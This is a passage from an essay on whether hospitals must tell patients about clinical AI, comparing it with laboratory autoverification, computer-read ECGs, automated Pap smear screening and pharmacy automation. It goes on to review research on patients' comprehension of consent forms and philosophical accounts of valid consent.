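A hospital can make patients aware of AI through posters, letters and its website without asking each one for consent, and health services could run public campaigns. Under the version of the WHO guidance published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022), health-care institutions are to publish regular information about why they adopted a system, how they use it, its known limitations and how they will keep evaluating it. If patients learned enough from these sources, they would come to expect AI, and the hospital could appeal to that expectation without relying on ignorance it had caused.

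This is a good answer to the circularity objection, but people may not learn what is published. A hospital could check by asking a random sample of patients how they think it reads their scans, before anyone mentions AI. Suppose 20 in 100 mention software before the campaign and 85 in 100 afterwards. The hospital could then reasonably say that most patients expect software to be used. The other 15 would still have the wrong idea, but a sentence in the appointment letter would be easy to add and might reach many of them.

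The information would also have to be specific. If a poster says only that the hospital uses AI to improve care, a patient may think of billing or a chatbot on the website. She would learn more if it said that software helps decide whether one or two radiologists look at her mammogram. That is the change in Sweden that a woman who values a second human opinion would most want to know about.

A patient can know all this without having agreed to it. In the Pew survey, 53% of adults felt they had little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. A campaign could inform these people without giving them any more say. If a clinic still offers a reading without AI, it should say so in its public information and explain how to ask for one. If it no longer does, a consent form would be misleading, because a woman who refused to sign could only go without her mammogram.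 It would be more honest to tell her how the clinic reads mammograms and let her decide whether to have one.

The clinic would have to repeat the exercise whenever the software's role changed, because women who had learned to expect a program that helps radiologists would not necessarily expect one that clears mammograms without a radiologist looking at them.

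## Automation that laboratories and pharmacies do not disclose

Pruski compares medical AI with the machines that analyse blood. He points out that a patient who gives blood trusts the laboratory to choose a suitable method. He thinks her consent is adequate without any mention of the machine, because accreditors inspect the laboratory, its staff hold licences and regulators control its equipment. If medical AI had similar safeguards, he argues, clinicians would not need to mention it either.

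Besides familiarity, the argument depends on how well safeguards work where hospitals already use automation without telling patients, and on whether clinical AI has similar safeguards.

### A blood sample in an automated laboratory

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure had given blood at the Turkish hospital that Çinpolat studied. A barcode on the tube links it to her record and to the tests her doctor ordered. An analyser measures the potassium. A program called middleware, which connects the analysers to the laboratory's records, checks the result against the laboratory's rules. If the result meets them all, it goes straight to her doctor.

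Some rules concern the analyser. Staff regularly run control samples with known contents, and the program stops releasing results if the measurements stray too far from the expected values. It also stops if the analyser reports a problem, such as a clot in the sample.

Other rules concern the blood itself. Red cells contain a lot of potassium, so if they burst in the tube, the potassium result will be too high. The analyser estimates the damage, and if it is too great, the program holds back the result. A potassium level above 7 mmol/L (millimoles per litre) together with low calcium suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive used in some blood tubes. If a result is dangerously abnormal, staff alert the clinician and a specialist checks it.

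The program also compares each result with the patient's previous one, if she has had the same test in the past 90 days. The laboratory calculated the largest change it would accept, as a percentage, with this formula:

Limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

CVa measures how much the laboratory's measurements vary, and CVw how much a person's level naturally varies. The √2 accounts for this variation in both the old result and the new one. For potassium, the limit came to 14.4%, which implies a combined variation of about 5.2%.

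Suppose the laboratory's normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L, and the woman's result two months ago was 4.0. If today's result is 4.5, it has risen by 12.5% and the program releases it. If it is 4.6, it has risen by 15% and goes to a specialist, even though 4.6 is within the normal range. If her last test had been four months ago, the program would have ignored it and released the 4.6. A result of 5.4 would go to a specialist whatever her earlier result, because it is outside the range.

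The factor of 1.96 means that about 1 in 20 patients whose potassium has not really changed will still exceed the limit. The rule can also miss a mistake. If somebody had swapped the woman's tube with one from a patient whose potassium was 4.2, the apparent change would be only 5%, and her doctor would receive the other patient's result.

Specialists reviewed more tubes than Çinpolat's figure of 71% of results released automatically suggests. Only 21% of tubes had every result released without a specialist's check, because one doubtful result is enough to bring in a specialist. If each result had an independent 71% chance of automatic release, a tube with five tests would avoid review only 18% of the time (0.71⁵). The automatic release rate also varied by test, from 97.7% for LDL cholesterol to 23.5% for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure.

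Other laboratories leave much less to people. *Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of results released automatically at the University of Iowa rose from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. By the end, those results included many that were dangerously abnormal. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes a Chinese laboratory that issues about 80,000 reports a day automatically. Blood counts are harder to automate because people still have to examine some samples under a microscope. *Use of middleware data to dissect and optimize hematology autoverification* cites automatic release rates of 76% to 85% for blood counts, compared with over 90% for many chemistry tests.

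In Iowa, the share of laboratory results that a person reviewed fell from 60% to 0.5%. Few AI tools have removed as much human review from a medical service. If the loss of human review were always a reason to tell patients, laboratories should have been telling them about this automation for years.

Automated laboratories make mistakes. *The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors*, a study of incident reports, found that 77.1% of reported errors arose before the sample was analysed, 13.5% during analysis and 8.0% afterwards. The earlier errors, such as a badly taken sample, tend to stop or delay the test. Later errors did patients more harm because they take longer to detect and more often lead to the wrong treatment.

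The Mayo Clinic found a fault in its system for automatically releasing test results, Titus (2022) reported in the magazine CAP Today. A new instrument warned of burst red cells with a different message from the old one, and nobody had updated the middleware to recognise it. For three tests, the system therefore failed to hold back results that might be wrong. The laboratory traced the cause after a technologist noticed that one test had not stopped when it should have. Darci Block, the laboratory's co-director, said that staff had not run enough patient samples through the whole system before relying on it.

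The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires them to test automatic release before they use it and again after any change that could affect its rules. A laboratory subject to this requirement can still miss something, as the Mayo Clinic's did. But the clinic's staff knew what the program should have done, so they could recognise and repair the failure. A notice to patients would not have helped, since no patient could have spotted the missing message.

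### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Doctors have used programs that interpret electrocardiograms for more than 30 years, usually without telling patients. Not telling them would be hard to defend if it depended on the programs being almost always right.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, rechecked electrocardiograms from 988 patients at Swedish health centres. A computer program had diagnosed each patient with atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, heart rhythm disorders that doctors often treat with anticoagulants (drugs that reduce clotting) to prevent strokes. The program was wrong in 89 cases (9%). It was wrong more often when it diagnosed atrial flutter (34%) than when it diagnosed atrial fibrillation (7%).

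A doctor was supposed to catch these mistakes. The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 cases the doctor had accepted the program's error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, which put them at risk of a major bleed, though none had one according to their records. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

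In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found mistakes in about 39% of readings from 526 people with heart complaints. That is higher than the Swedish study's figure, partly because it covers every kind of mistake, including abnormalities the program missed. The Swedish study looked only at two diagnoses the program had made. Among people aged 60 or over, 46% of readings were wrong, and among younger people, 32% were.

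Even so, the programs may help doctors on average. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which junior doctors interpreted tracings with and without a computer's suggestion. Correct suggestions raised the share of correct interpretations from 53% to 68%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 57% to 48%. If the computer is right with probability *p*, the average gain is 15*p* − 9(1 − *p*) percentage points, which is positive when *p* is above 37.5%. A program that was right 61% of the time would add almost 6 points. This estimate is rough because the doctors and tracings in the trial differed from those in the other studies. It also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

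This gives doctors a reason to use such programs, but it doesn't show that a doctor's check keeps patients safe. In Sweden, that check failed in almost half the cases where the researchers could assess it. Electrocardiograms are therefore a precedent for not mentioning software, but they give little support to Pruski's claim that good safeguards make disclosure unnecessary.

Lindow and colleagues suggest a better safeguard. Sweden refers everyone who starts anticoagulants to a specialist service, which could have experts recheck the electrocardiograms. Until such checks begin, a doctor should tell the patient before prescribing an anticoagulant if no expert has confirmed the diagnosis. That uncertainty matters to the patient whether a program or an inexperienced doctor made the first reading.

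### Cervical smears and an early consent form

In cervical screening, some doctors did ask patients to consent to a computer's involvement. In a smear test, laboratory staff check cells from the cervix on a glass slide for abnormal ones that could lead to cancer. In November 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved PAPNET, a system for rechecking slides that people had already classed as normal. Its developers had trained it on images of slides, and today people would probably call it AI. According to an FDA article, it picked out the 128 cells or clusters most likely to be abnormal and showed them to laboratory staff.

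Brian Levitt, a gynaecologist in Georgia, gave each patient a form on which she could accept or refuse a second check of her Pap smear by PAPNET, according to Relias Media's *Screening with PapNet is better, but cost/benefit ratio questioned*. The check cost $49, and many insurers did not cover it. White (1996), in *University Of Florida Study To Test New Pap Smear Technology*, reported a charge of about $40 that most insurers would not pay. Patients were deciding whether to buy an optional extra, so they would have needed a form even if a person had done the second check.

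A study of 5,478 smears, described by Relias Media, found that PAPNET detected one more abnormal smear for every 913 it rechecked. At about $50 a slide, each extra abnormal smear cost roughly $45,000 to find. Levitt said most of his patients were willing to pay. The manufacturer disputed the study, arguing that the women in it were younger and healthier than average.

A later system, AutoPap, changed laboratories' work more than PAPNET, which added a second look to slides that a person had already read. AutoPap could identify up to 25% of slides as needing no further review, according to a copy of its approval statement on the medical device site Beudamed. CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reports that laboratories could file these slides as normal without anyone looking at them. Laboratories could not use AutoPap for slides they had marked as high-risk.

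The Bethesda System, the standard format for smear reports, does require disclosure to the clinician. In its guidance on the 2001 version, IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, tells laboratories to name any automated device that examined the slide and give its result. The requirement remained after the technology was no longer new. MSD Manuals' *Bethesda Classification of Cervical Cytology*, which draws on the 2014 version, still includes it. A woman would learn about the device only if she read her report or her doctor mentioned it. But the record lets her doctor answer truthfully if she asks, and helps the laboratory find the affected slides if the device turns out to be faulty.

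Evidence on how well these systems worked is mixed. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared automated and manual reading in a trial with more than 70,000 samples from English women. When a machine selected the parts of a slide to examine, staff detected 8% fewer cases of moderate or severe precancer than staff who read slides manually. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown staff the abnormal cells, but they did not recognise them.

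The trial also tested a function that, like AutoPap, marked slides as needing no review. The 22% of slides it marked contained only 3.1% of the precancers the trial detected. The two results are not directly comparable, but they cast doubt on the assumption that patients are safest when a person looks at everything. The researchers recommended against machine-guided reading by staff but found the no-review function very reliable.

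Newer AI may do better. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 700,000 women, AI-assisted reading detected more precancers than manual reading, and laboratory staff confirmed more than 99% of the results that the AI classed as normal. The FDA has reviewed Hologic's Genius system, in which an AI algorithm helps staff review digital images of smears. Neither MAVARIC nor the experience with PAPNET can establish how accurate Genius is. Calling a new system by an old name, such as "computer-assisted screening", can make it seem better established than it is.

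### A prescription in an automated pharmacy

Suppose the woman's doctor renews her prescription for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The pharmacy's software compares it with her allergies and her other medicines. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so the software may warn the pharmacist if the woman also takes spironolactone, which can also raise it. Some patients take both on purpose and have regular blood tests, so the pharmacist has to judge whether the warning matters.

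In a highly automated pharmacy, a robot then picks the tablets. Staff scan a barcode to confirm that the product matches the prescription, and a pharmacist makes a final check before the woman receives it. The scan can't detect an error in the prescription itself. If the doctor accidentally ordered ten times the right dose, every scan could succeed, and the software's dose check or the pharmacist would have to catch the mistake.

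Pharmacies made errors long before they had this much automation. In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues observed 50 American pharmacies and found 77 errors in 4,481 prescriptions, or 1.7%. They judged five of these errors clinically important, about 1 in 900 prescriptions. Eric Poon and colleagues reported in 2006 that barcode scanning at a hospital pharmacy prevented more than 90% of the errors it was designed to catch, provided that staff scanned every dose. Both studies are old, but they show that researchers can measure dispensing errors directly by comparing what is in the bottle with what the doctor ordered.

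Patients don't usually hear about the robot or the scanner, but many American states require pharmacists to tell patients when they replace a branded medicine with a generic one, and some require the patient's consent. The generic contains the same active ingredient but may look different, cost less and contain different dyes or fillers. A woman who gets white tablets instead of her usual pink ones might think the pharmacy has made a mistake, or might even take both kinds.

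Some states require pharmacies to tell patients when another pharmacy will fill a prescription. Even if the tablets are identical, a second company now has the patient's details, and the patient needs to know whom to call if something is wrong.

Pharmacies tell patients about changes to what they receive or who is responsible for it, even when the change is routine. Generic medicines are extremely common, but it is still useful to tell a patient that her tablets will look different. A robot that puts the usual tablets in the usual bottle changes nothing that she would notice or need to act on.

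Software that measures potassium does not change what the patient receives, because her doctor still interprets the result. An AI-drafted message might, because a patient who writes to her doctor may want the doctor's personal attention as well as correct advice. If a hospital sends her scan to an outside company's software, that also changes who has her data. Both changes remain even when the practice becomes common.

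### What protects patients instead of consent

Laboratories and pharmacies rely on accreditation, licensed staff, device regulation, outside tests of accuracy and records that make errors traceable. Clinical AI has counterparts to most of these, but they vary widely between systems.

Accreditors require laboratories to show that their automatic release systems work. Hospitals have more freedom over how they check AI. In 2024, about a quarter of the American hospitals that used predictive models either had not tested any of them for bias or did not know whether they had. A patient can assume that an accredited laboratory runs control samples, but she cannot assume that her hospital has a good AI committee, though it may have one.

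Doctors who use AI are licensed, like pharmacists and laboratory specialists, but a medical licence doesn't show that a doctor can tell when a particular program is wrong. The Swedish family doctors were entitled to interpret electrocardiograms, and they still accepted 36 of 77 false diagnoses. A licence protects patients from a program's mistakes only if its holder has the skill and time to find them.

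Device regulation is the closest match. The FDA reviewed PAPNET and AutoPap, and it reviews AI that analyses medical images. However, American law exempts some decision-support software if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and programs that only draft messages may not count as medical devices either. In Britain, Pruski points to NICE's framework for evaluating digital health technologies and to NHS standards for clinical safety and data security. The NHS standards include separate safety standards for the manufacturer and for the organisation that uses the product, so a hospital has safety duties of its own.

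Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing. An outside body sends them samples whose contents it knows, and they must test these as they would a patient's. This can expose errors that a laboratory's own controls miss. Most clinical AI has no comparable routine test.

Such a test would be harder to design for mammography than for potassium. A laboratory can detect a fault in its potassium measurements on the same day, but a clinic could screen thousands of women without being sure that anything had changed. In the Scottish evaluation, screening found 117 cancers among 10,889 women, so a clinic would have to screen about 4,700 women to find 50. Suppose a change to the scanner reduced the share of cancers that the software marked from 80% to 70%. Among 50 cancers, it would mark about 35 instead of 40, and chance typically moves that number by about 3 in either direction. Some missed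 cancers would also not be found for a year or two.

A hospital could get some of the same protection by keeping a set of old mammograms with known outcomes as control samples and running the software on them after every update. This would not reveal a problem with a new scanner or a change in the kinds of women who attend, so the hospital would also have to follow up its current patients.

Laboratories can often trace a mistake to a sample, an instrument or a rule. Çinpolat's program recorded which rule had stopped each result, and the Mayo Clinic used this kind of detail to find the missing message. For AI, Pruski mentions Britain's Yellow Card scheme and the FDA's MAUDE database, which collect reports of problems with medical devices. Anyone, including patients, can report to the Yellow Card scheme. But people can only report problems they notice, and doctors used the Epic Sepsis Model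 for years without realising how many cases it missed. Hospitals therefore also need to compare an AI system's results with what later happened to patients.

### How far the comparison goes

Pruski argues that automating a procedure doesn't make it a different kind of procedure. A blood test is still a blood test when a machine performs it, and keyhole surgery is still keyhole surgery when the surgeon uses a robot. He adds that some machines already adjust treatment by themselves. Certain ventilators change how they deliver air, within limits, and a device called MIRUS does the same with doses of inhaled sedatives. The five radiologists who compared AI to image processing had a similar view, and saw no need to tell patients about it.

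Others doubt that AI belongs with these tools. Rodriguez distinguishes background tools from systems that take part in a medical judgement. In the article that Stanford Health Policy summarises, Mello and colleagues ask whether AI should be treated like electrocardiogram readers, and cite evidence that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. In one survey, 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

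The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular system than for AI in general. It is reasonable for a laboratory not to disclose the automation in its potassium test because the task is narrow, the control samples have known values, and staff can measure the error. The test also involves few value judgements, the laboratory checks it after changes, and a specialist is responsible for the result. The table applies these criteria to the five running cases.

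| | Blood analyser | Electrocardiogram | Mammography | Drafted message | Renewal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Known right answer | Yes | Usually, from experts | Yes, but sometimes years later | Only for facts | Only in part |
| Error measured and acceptable | Yes | Measured, but often high | Yes, in a large trial | Depends on the message | Not yet established |
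| Few value judgements | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Checks after updates | Required | Depend on the clinic | Depend on the clinic | Depend on the clinic | Depend on the agreement |
| Person who answers for the result | Laboratory specialist | Doctor | Radiologist | Doctor, if she reads it | Doctor, while review continues |

Only the blood analyser clearly passes all six, and even it depends on a few value judgments. Çinpolat's laboratory consulted clinicians about which results were dangerous enough to need an urgent call, and a wider limit for automatic release would save specialists' time but let more errors through. These choices affect how carefully the laboratory checks a result but don't determine which treatment the patient gets.

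Software that interprets electrocardiograms falls short mainly on accuracy. Its task is fairly narrow, but it names a disease instead of just reporting a measurement, and a doctor who accepts the diagnosis may start treatment. Improving the software or having experts routinely check its results could bring accuracy much closer to the blood analyser's, so disclosure to patients need not be permanent.

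AI-supported mammography comes close to not needing disclosure when radiologists still read every image. The Swedish trial measured its accuracy, and a radiologist remains responsible. It falls short because it involves a value judgement about how to trade missed cancers against false alarms, though reading without AI involves the same judgement. Updates are the harder problem, because American law lets manufacturers agree some of them with the FDA in advance, and the software can then change without a new application. A clinic that doesn't recheck it may be relying on a trial of an older version.

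In the smear trial, the slides the machine set aside contained few of the precancers, which suggests that software might also safely clear some mammograms by itself. But clinics would still have to correct the belief that a radiologist had looked at every image.

The drafted message fails because its task is open-ended. Staff can check whether an appointment confirmation is correct, but a reply to a frightened patient can be accurate and still be unkind or miss her question. The doctor is responsible if she reads the draft carefully, but the electrocardiogram studies show how easily doctors accept a computer's suggestion.

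The renewal agent and the automated pharmacy share some steps, such as checking for drug interactions, but the agent decides whether a patient should have a prescription, while the pharmacy's robot fills one that a clinician has already approved. Patients' familiarity with pharmacy robots is therefore no reason to stop telling them about the agent.

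## How much people understand of what they consent to

If hospitals told patients about every AI system they use, many patients would probably not understand what they were told. People regularly sign consent forms without grasping basic facts in them, so a hospital might conclude that telling them about AI is a waste of time. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, because researchers usually need written consent and have often tested afterward what participants knew.

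### What trial participants understand

In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015), Tam, Huy and colleagues pooled 103 studies of adult patients, parents who had decided for a child, and a few children.

| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
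| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Its risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The name of at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo (dummy treatment) was for | 53.3% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment (randomisation) | 52.1% |

Participants knew their rights better than they knew how the trials worked. The averages combine studies with very different results, and the true share of participants who understood randomisation could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 63%.

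Results also depended on how and when researchers asked. Participants did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The longer researchers waited, the fewer participants could name a risk. Some may have understood the risks when they agreed and forgotten them later, which would not make their decision uninformed.

In poorer countries, fewer participants understood that they could refuse or withdraw. Amulya Mandava and co-authors had already noticed this in a 2012 review comparing richer and poorer countries. Tam and colleagues suggest that patients in poorer countries may not dare to refuse for fear of their doctor's disapproval. If so, a participant who says she can't withdraw may have understood the form but not believed it.

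The analysis found no improvement in people's understanding of trials over 30 years. Perhaps the share of people who understand them is already as high as it will get, or trials have become harder to explain, or researchers have not tried hard enough. The analysis may also have been too weak to detect an improvement.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants' knowledge with questionnaires. It concludes that only a small minority understood randomisation, placebos and risks. Many of the results it lists are less bleak than that. The share who understood randomisation, for example, ranged from 10% in one study to 96% in a subgroup of another. But here too, people understood their rights better than the risks. Of 50 American cancer patients, 90% knew they could withdraw and only 20% understood the risks.

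Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study of 105 people with rheumatic diseases, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high when tested. In an Italian study that let participants look up answers in the consent form, their understanding of the benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage. Some people who seem not to understand a consent form may therefore just not have found the relevant information.

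### From trials to ordinary care

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than trial participants, and perhaps less, because doctors take more trouble to explain research. They acknowledge that few researchers have checked.

Some of the worst results in trials concern randomisation and placebos, which a woman having a routine mammogram doesn't need to know about. Risks and alternatives matter in both settings, and patients in ordinary care are often unsure about them. In *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment*, a survey at a cancer centre, 18% of patients were partly unclear about the goal of their treatment and another 7% did not know it at all. Most of those who did not know were receiving palliative care. 43% of patients said nobody had discussed alternative therapies with them. These are patients' own reports, so a test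 might have revealed more confusion.

People may find the use of AI harder to understand than their right to withdraw, as they do with randomisation. A leaflet explaining that software decides whether one or two radiologists will look at a mammogram describes something that happens out of sight and that most women have never had to think about. They may find it easier to remember that they can refuse than to remember what the software does.

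### What consent forms say about AI

Patients may not understand the AI used in a trial because nobody has explained it to them. In *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined consent forms from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, for 114 trials that involved AI. Of these forms, 66 (58%) did not disclose the type of AI or what it was for, although the trials' register entries were often more informative. Another gap was risk, which 21 forms (18%) did not mention at all.

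The researchers also checked whether a form was short enough to read in ten minutes and easy enough for the general public. Only 16 forms (14%) passed both tests. To measure difficulty, they used an index called SMOG, which counts words of three or more syllables:

SMOG = 1.0430 × √(long words × 30 ÷ sentences) + 3.1291

A form had to score below 13, roughly the level of a first-year college student. A text with 90 long words in 30 sentences scores just over 13. To pass, a form therefore had to average fewer than three long words per sentence, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" contains two.

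A consent form could pass the SMOG readability test and still be too hard for most American adults. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 54% of them read below the level expected of an eleven- or twelve-year-old.

All 114 forms told participants that they could withdraw, but 51 did not say what would happen to their data if they did. Another 29 said that researchers would keep using data they had already collected, and only 4 gave participants a choice. A participant might remember that she can withdraw, which is the fact people understand best, but wrongly assume that withdrawing also removes her data from the study.

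The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the study in July 2026. The following month, its publisher promoted the study in *Decoding Informed Consent*, where Ramos (2026) writes that the omissions leave participants unaware of the technology behind their care. The study can't establish that, because Su and colleagues read forms and did not test participants. Staff may have explained the AI aloud, and the forms participants signed may have differed from the public versions. The study does show that many forms tell patients little about the AI, so patients' poor understanding of it would be weak evidence that they can't understand it.

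Su and colleagues propose a checklist of 15 minimum requirements for consent forms. Among other things, a form would have to describe the AI's role and autonomy, its risks, and how data is handled, while remaining readable in ten minutes. The more a form has to describe, the harder it is to keep it that short. The four experts who reviewed the checklist rated the items on data 4.9 out of 5 on average, but those on readability only 3.7.

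### Can better forms help?

Emanuel and colleagues randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of three consent forms for the same stroke-prevention trial. A drug company had used the long version in a real trial. The researchers made the medium version by rewriting the long one in plainer language, with tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits, and the short version by adapting an FDA template. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

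| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the short form, which used equally plain language, did not score significantly better overall than readers of the long one, so people apparently needed both simple wording and enough detail. Almost everyone felt well informed, including readers of the long form, even though more than two-thirds of them could not identify the drug's most common risk. A hospital will therefore learn very little about what patients understand if it only asks them whether they understood.

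The participants were healthy, the trial was hypothetical, and a timer on each page encouraged them to read it. Patients making a real decision might read more carefully or be too worried to concentrate.

Shortening a consent form has not always improved understanding, but it can reduce how much people have to read without making them understand less. Christine Grady and colleagues cut the form for an international trial called START by almost 70%, and participants understood it no better than the original, according to MDedge's *Simplifying consent forms doesn't affect patient comprehension*. They understood more when staff mailed the form in advance and explained the study in person. Tamar Krishnamurti and Nichole Argo built a form around what potential participants chose as most important to them, which made it 86% shorter. In a test with 118 asthma patients, the new form worked as well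 as the old one and held their attention better, Carnegie Mellon University reported.

Adding videos to consent forms has done little to improve understanding. Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, randomly assigned 1,535 people who were considering a real study to read a text alone or with a video of a doctor, a patient or an animation. Of those who agreed to take part, 87% of the text-only group answered at least five of seven questions correctly, compared with 84% to 87% of the video groups. Scores were already so high with text alone that there was little room for improvement.

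Talking with patients seems more promising. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis in which longer discussions and improved forms raised understanding but multimedia did not. A clinician can also use teach-back, asking the patient to explain the information in her own words. Teach-back resembles the open-ended questions that exposed more confusion in the trials, and it lets the clinician correct a mistake before the patient decides.

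AI might help to explain its own use. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials. More than 80% of the people surveyed said the summaries improved their understanding, though the model made errors when it went beyond the original text. A test of what these readers had learned would be more convincing, because many of Emanuel's participants felt well informed but weren't.

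### Is consent valid without understanding?

Philosophers call consent valid if it releases somebody from a duty, such as a surgeon's duty not to cut a patient. They disagree about how much the patient must understand for consent to be valid. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) sets out the main positions.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as successful communication. The doctor must disclose the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives, and the patient must understand them. On this view, many participants in Tam's studies did not validly consent.

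Gopal Sreenivasan requires only that a participant understand what consenting means and have a basic description of what will happen to her, such as injections. Researchers must take reasonable steps to explain the rest, but her consent can be valid even if the explanation fails. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich likewise ask only that a person know that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to allow. David Wendler applies this kind of view to randomisation, arguing that researchers must disclose it but participants need not understand it. A hospital that accepted his view could not use patients' poor understanding as a reason to stop telling them about AI.

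Dougherty's view falls between these and starts with a duty to put people in a good position to choose. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian is injured taking a short cut across the site. Whether the officials can say "you chose to walk there" depends on what they did beforehand, including whether they warned people. Similarly, a surgeon who doesn't tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile can't rely on the man's signature if he would have refused had he known.

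The man's consent is invalid because the surgeon failed in a duty to help him decide and that failure explains why he agreed. If the missing information would not have changed his decision, the surgeon still acted negligently, but the consent is valid.

Taking reasonable steps fulfils this duty, even if those steps fail. A patient who receives a clear leaflet and chooses not to read it is responsible for her own ignorance. If she says she is confused, the doctor may have to explain further. Doctors also do not have to disclose dangers that nobody has discovered. Dougherty contrasts a researcher who gave a patient radium in 1900, before anyone knew the danger, with one who did so in 2000 without disclosing the danger.

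Disclosure is not always enough for valid consent. Imagine a medic trying to rescue a refugee trapped in a damaged building, without speaking his language. Pulling him out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would avoid that risk, but there is a 10% chance that the building will collapse and kill him first. The medic could also prop up the building, which would crush his foot. She can only gesture that she wants to move him, and he gives a thumbs-up. She has explained everything she can, but his gesture is not valid consent because he doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the other options. She has to act in his best interests instead.

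Dougherty concludes that to consent to an action, a person must understand its major risks and benefits and the alternatives to it, regardless of how much others were able to tell her. She doesn't need to understand every detail. A patient who can't follow the description of a side effect can still accept the risk if she knows roughly how likely and how bad it is.

Another reason to disclose, separate from the patient's choice, is that medicine has duties of transparency, which limit the power of doctors and researchers and help the public to trust them. Breaking such a duty is wrong even though the patient's consent remains valid. Similarly, a politician who illegally hides a donation does wrong, but he isn't trespassing if he accepts a dinner invitation from a neighbour who would have objected to the donor. The rule on donations exists so that the public can hold politicians to account,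 not to help people choose their guests.

Suppose a clinic starts using software to decide which mammograms need only one radiologist. A woman who knows roughly how often the test misses cancers may validly consent without understanding how the software works. But if the clinic had a duty to tell her about the change, and she would have gone elsewhere had she known, it can't rely on her consent. Even if no woman would have decided differently, the clinic may owe the public an account of how it reads mammograms. Dougherty leaves open whose view of relevance should determine what the clinic must tell her, and courts disagree on this.

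### From "not understood" to "not required"

Low average comprehension scores do not entitle a hospital to tell patients nothing about AI, even if information that patients don't understand can't help them decide. If 52 in every 100 participants understand randomisation, a researcher who stops mentioning it does nothing for the other 48 and makes the 52 worse off. Only about half of trial participants can name a risk, and nobody thinks that this allows researchers to withhold the risks.

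Patients may also respond to information even if they would do badly on a test of it. At NYU Langone, far fewer patients said they would accept an AI scribe after a longer description than after a brief one, so they had evidently taken in some of the longer description.

Poor comprehension undermines the hospital's use of a signature as proof. A patient's signature on a form doesn't establish that she knew about the AI, let alone that she accepted its faults.

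The three possible responses are to drop the form, improve it, or rely on institutions to protect patients. The case for dropping it is strongest when a hospital uses many AI systems. Suppose staff use 30 AI tools during one woman's hospital stay, from software that schedules her scan to a program that watches for sepsis. Explaining each tool to her for two minutes would take an hour. If she spent that hour reading about the tools instead, at the 238 words a minute that Emanuel and colleagues assume, she would read about 14,300 words, twice the length of their long form.

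Most of the German clinicians interviewed for *Informed Consent in Clinical Studies Involving Human Participants* worried that patients overlook critical information when it is surrounded by less relevant material. Dougherty accepts that the burden of disclosure, including time that doctors could spend treating people, may limit the duty to disclose.

But the hospital can disclose all 30 tools without spending an hour explaining them or using any of the 30 consent forms. If three of the tools could affect a decision the woman has to make, explaining those takes six minutes, and the hospital can list the other 27 on a page that she may read or ignore.

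Improving the form makes the most sense for those three tools. The gains in Emanuel's trial were large enough to matter, but almost a third of the people who read the best form still didn't know the drug's most common risk. For an important decision, a clinician should also talk to the patient.

Institutions can protect patients whether or not the patients understand what they are consenting to. Whole-genome sequencing, for example, can produce more information than a patient can absorb. Smith, in *When patients get overwhelmed, informed consent needs rethinking*, reports that bioethicists at the Cleveland Clinic advise doctors not to offer genetic tests without a clear benefit, and to consult an ethics committee about what to tell the patient, because a doctor who selects the information may be biased. *Clinical Trial Ethical Challenges in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* treats weak consent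 in trials in poorer countries partly as a failure of oversight, and recommends better training and administrative support for ethics committees.

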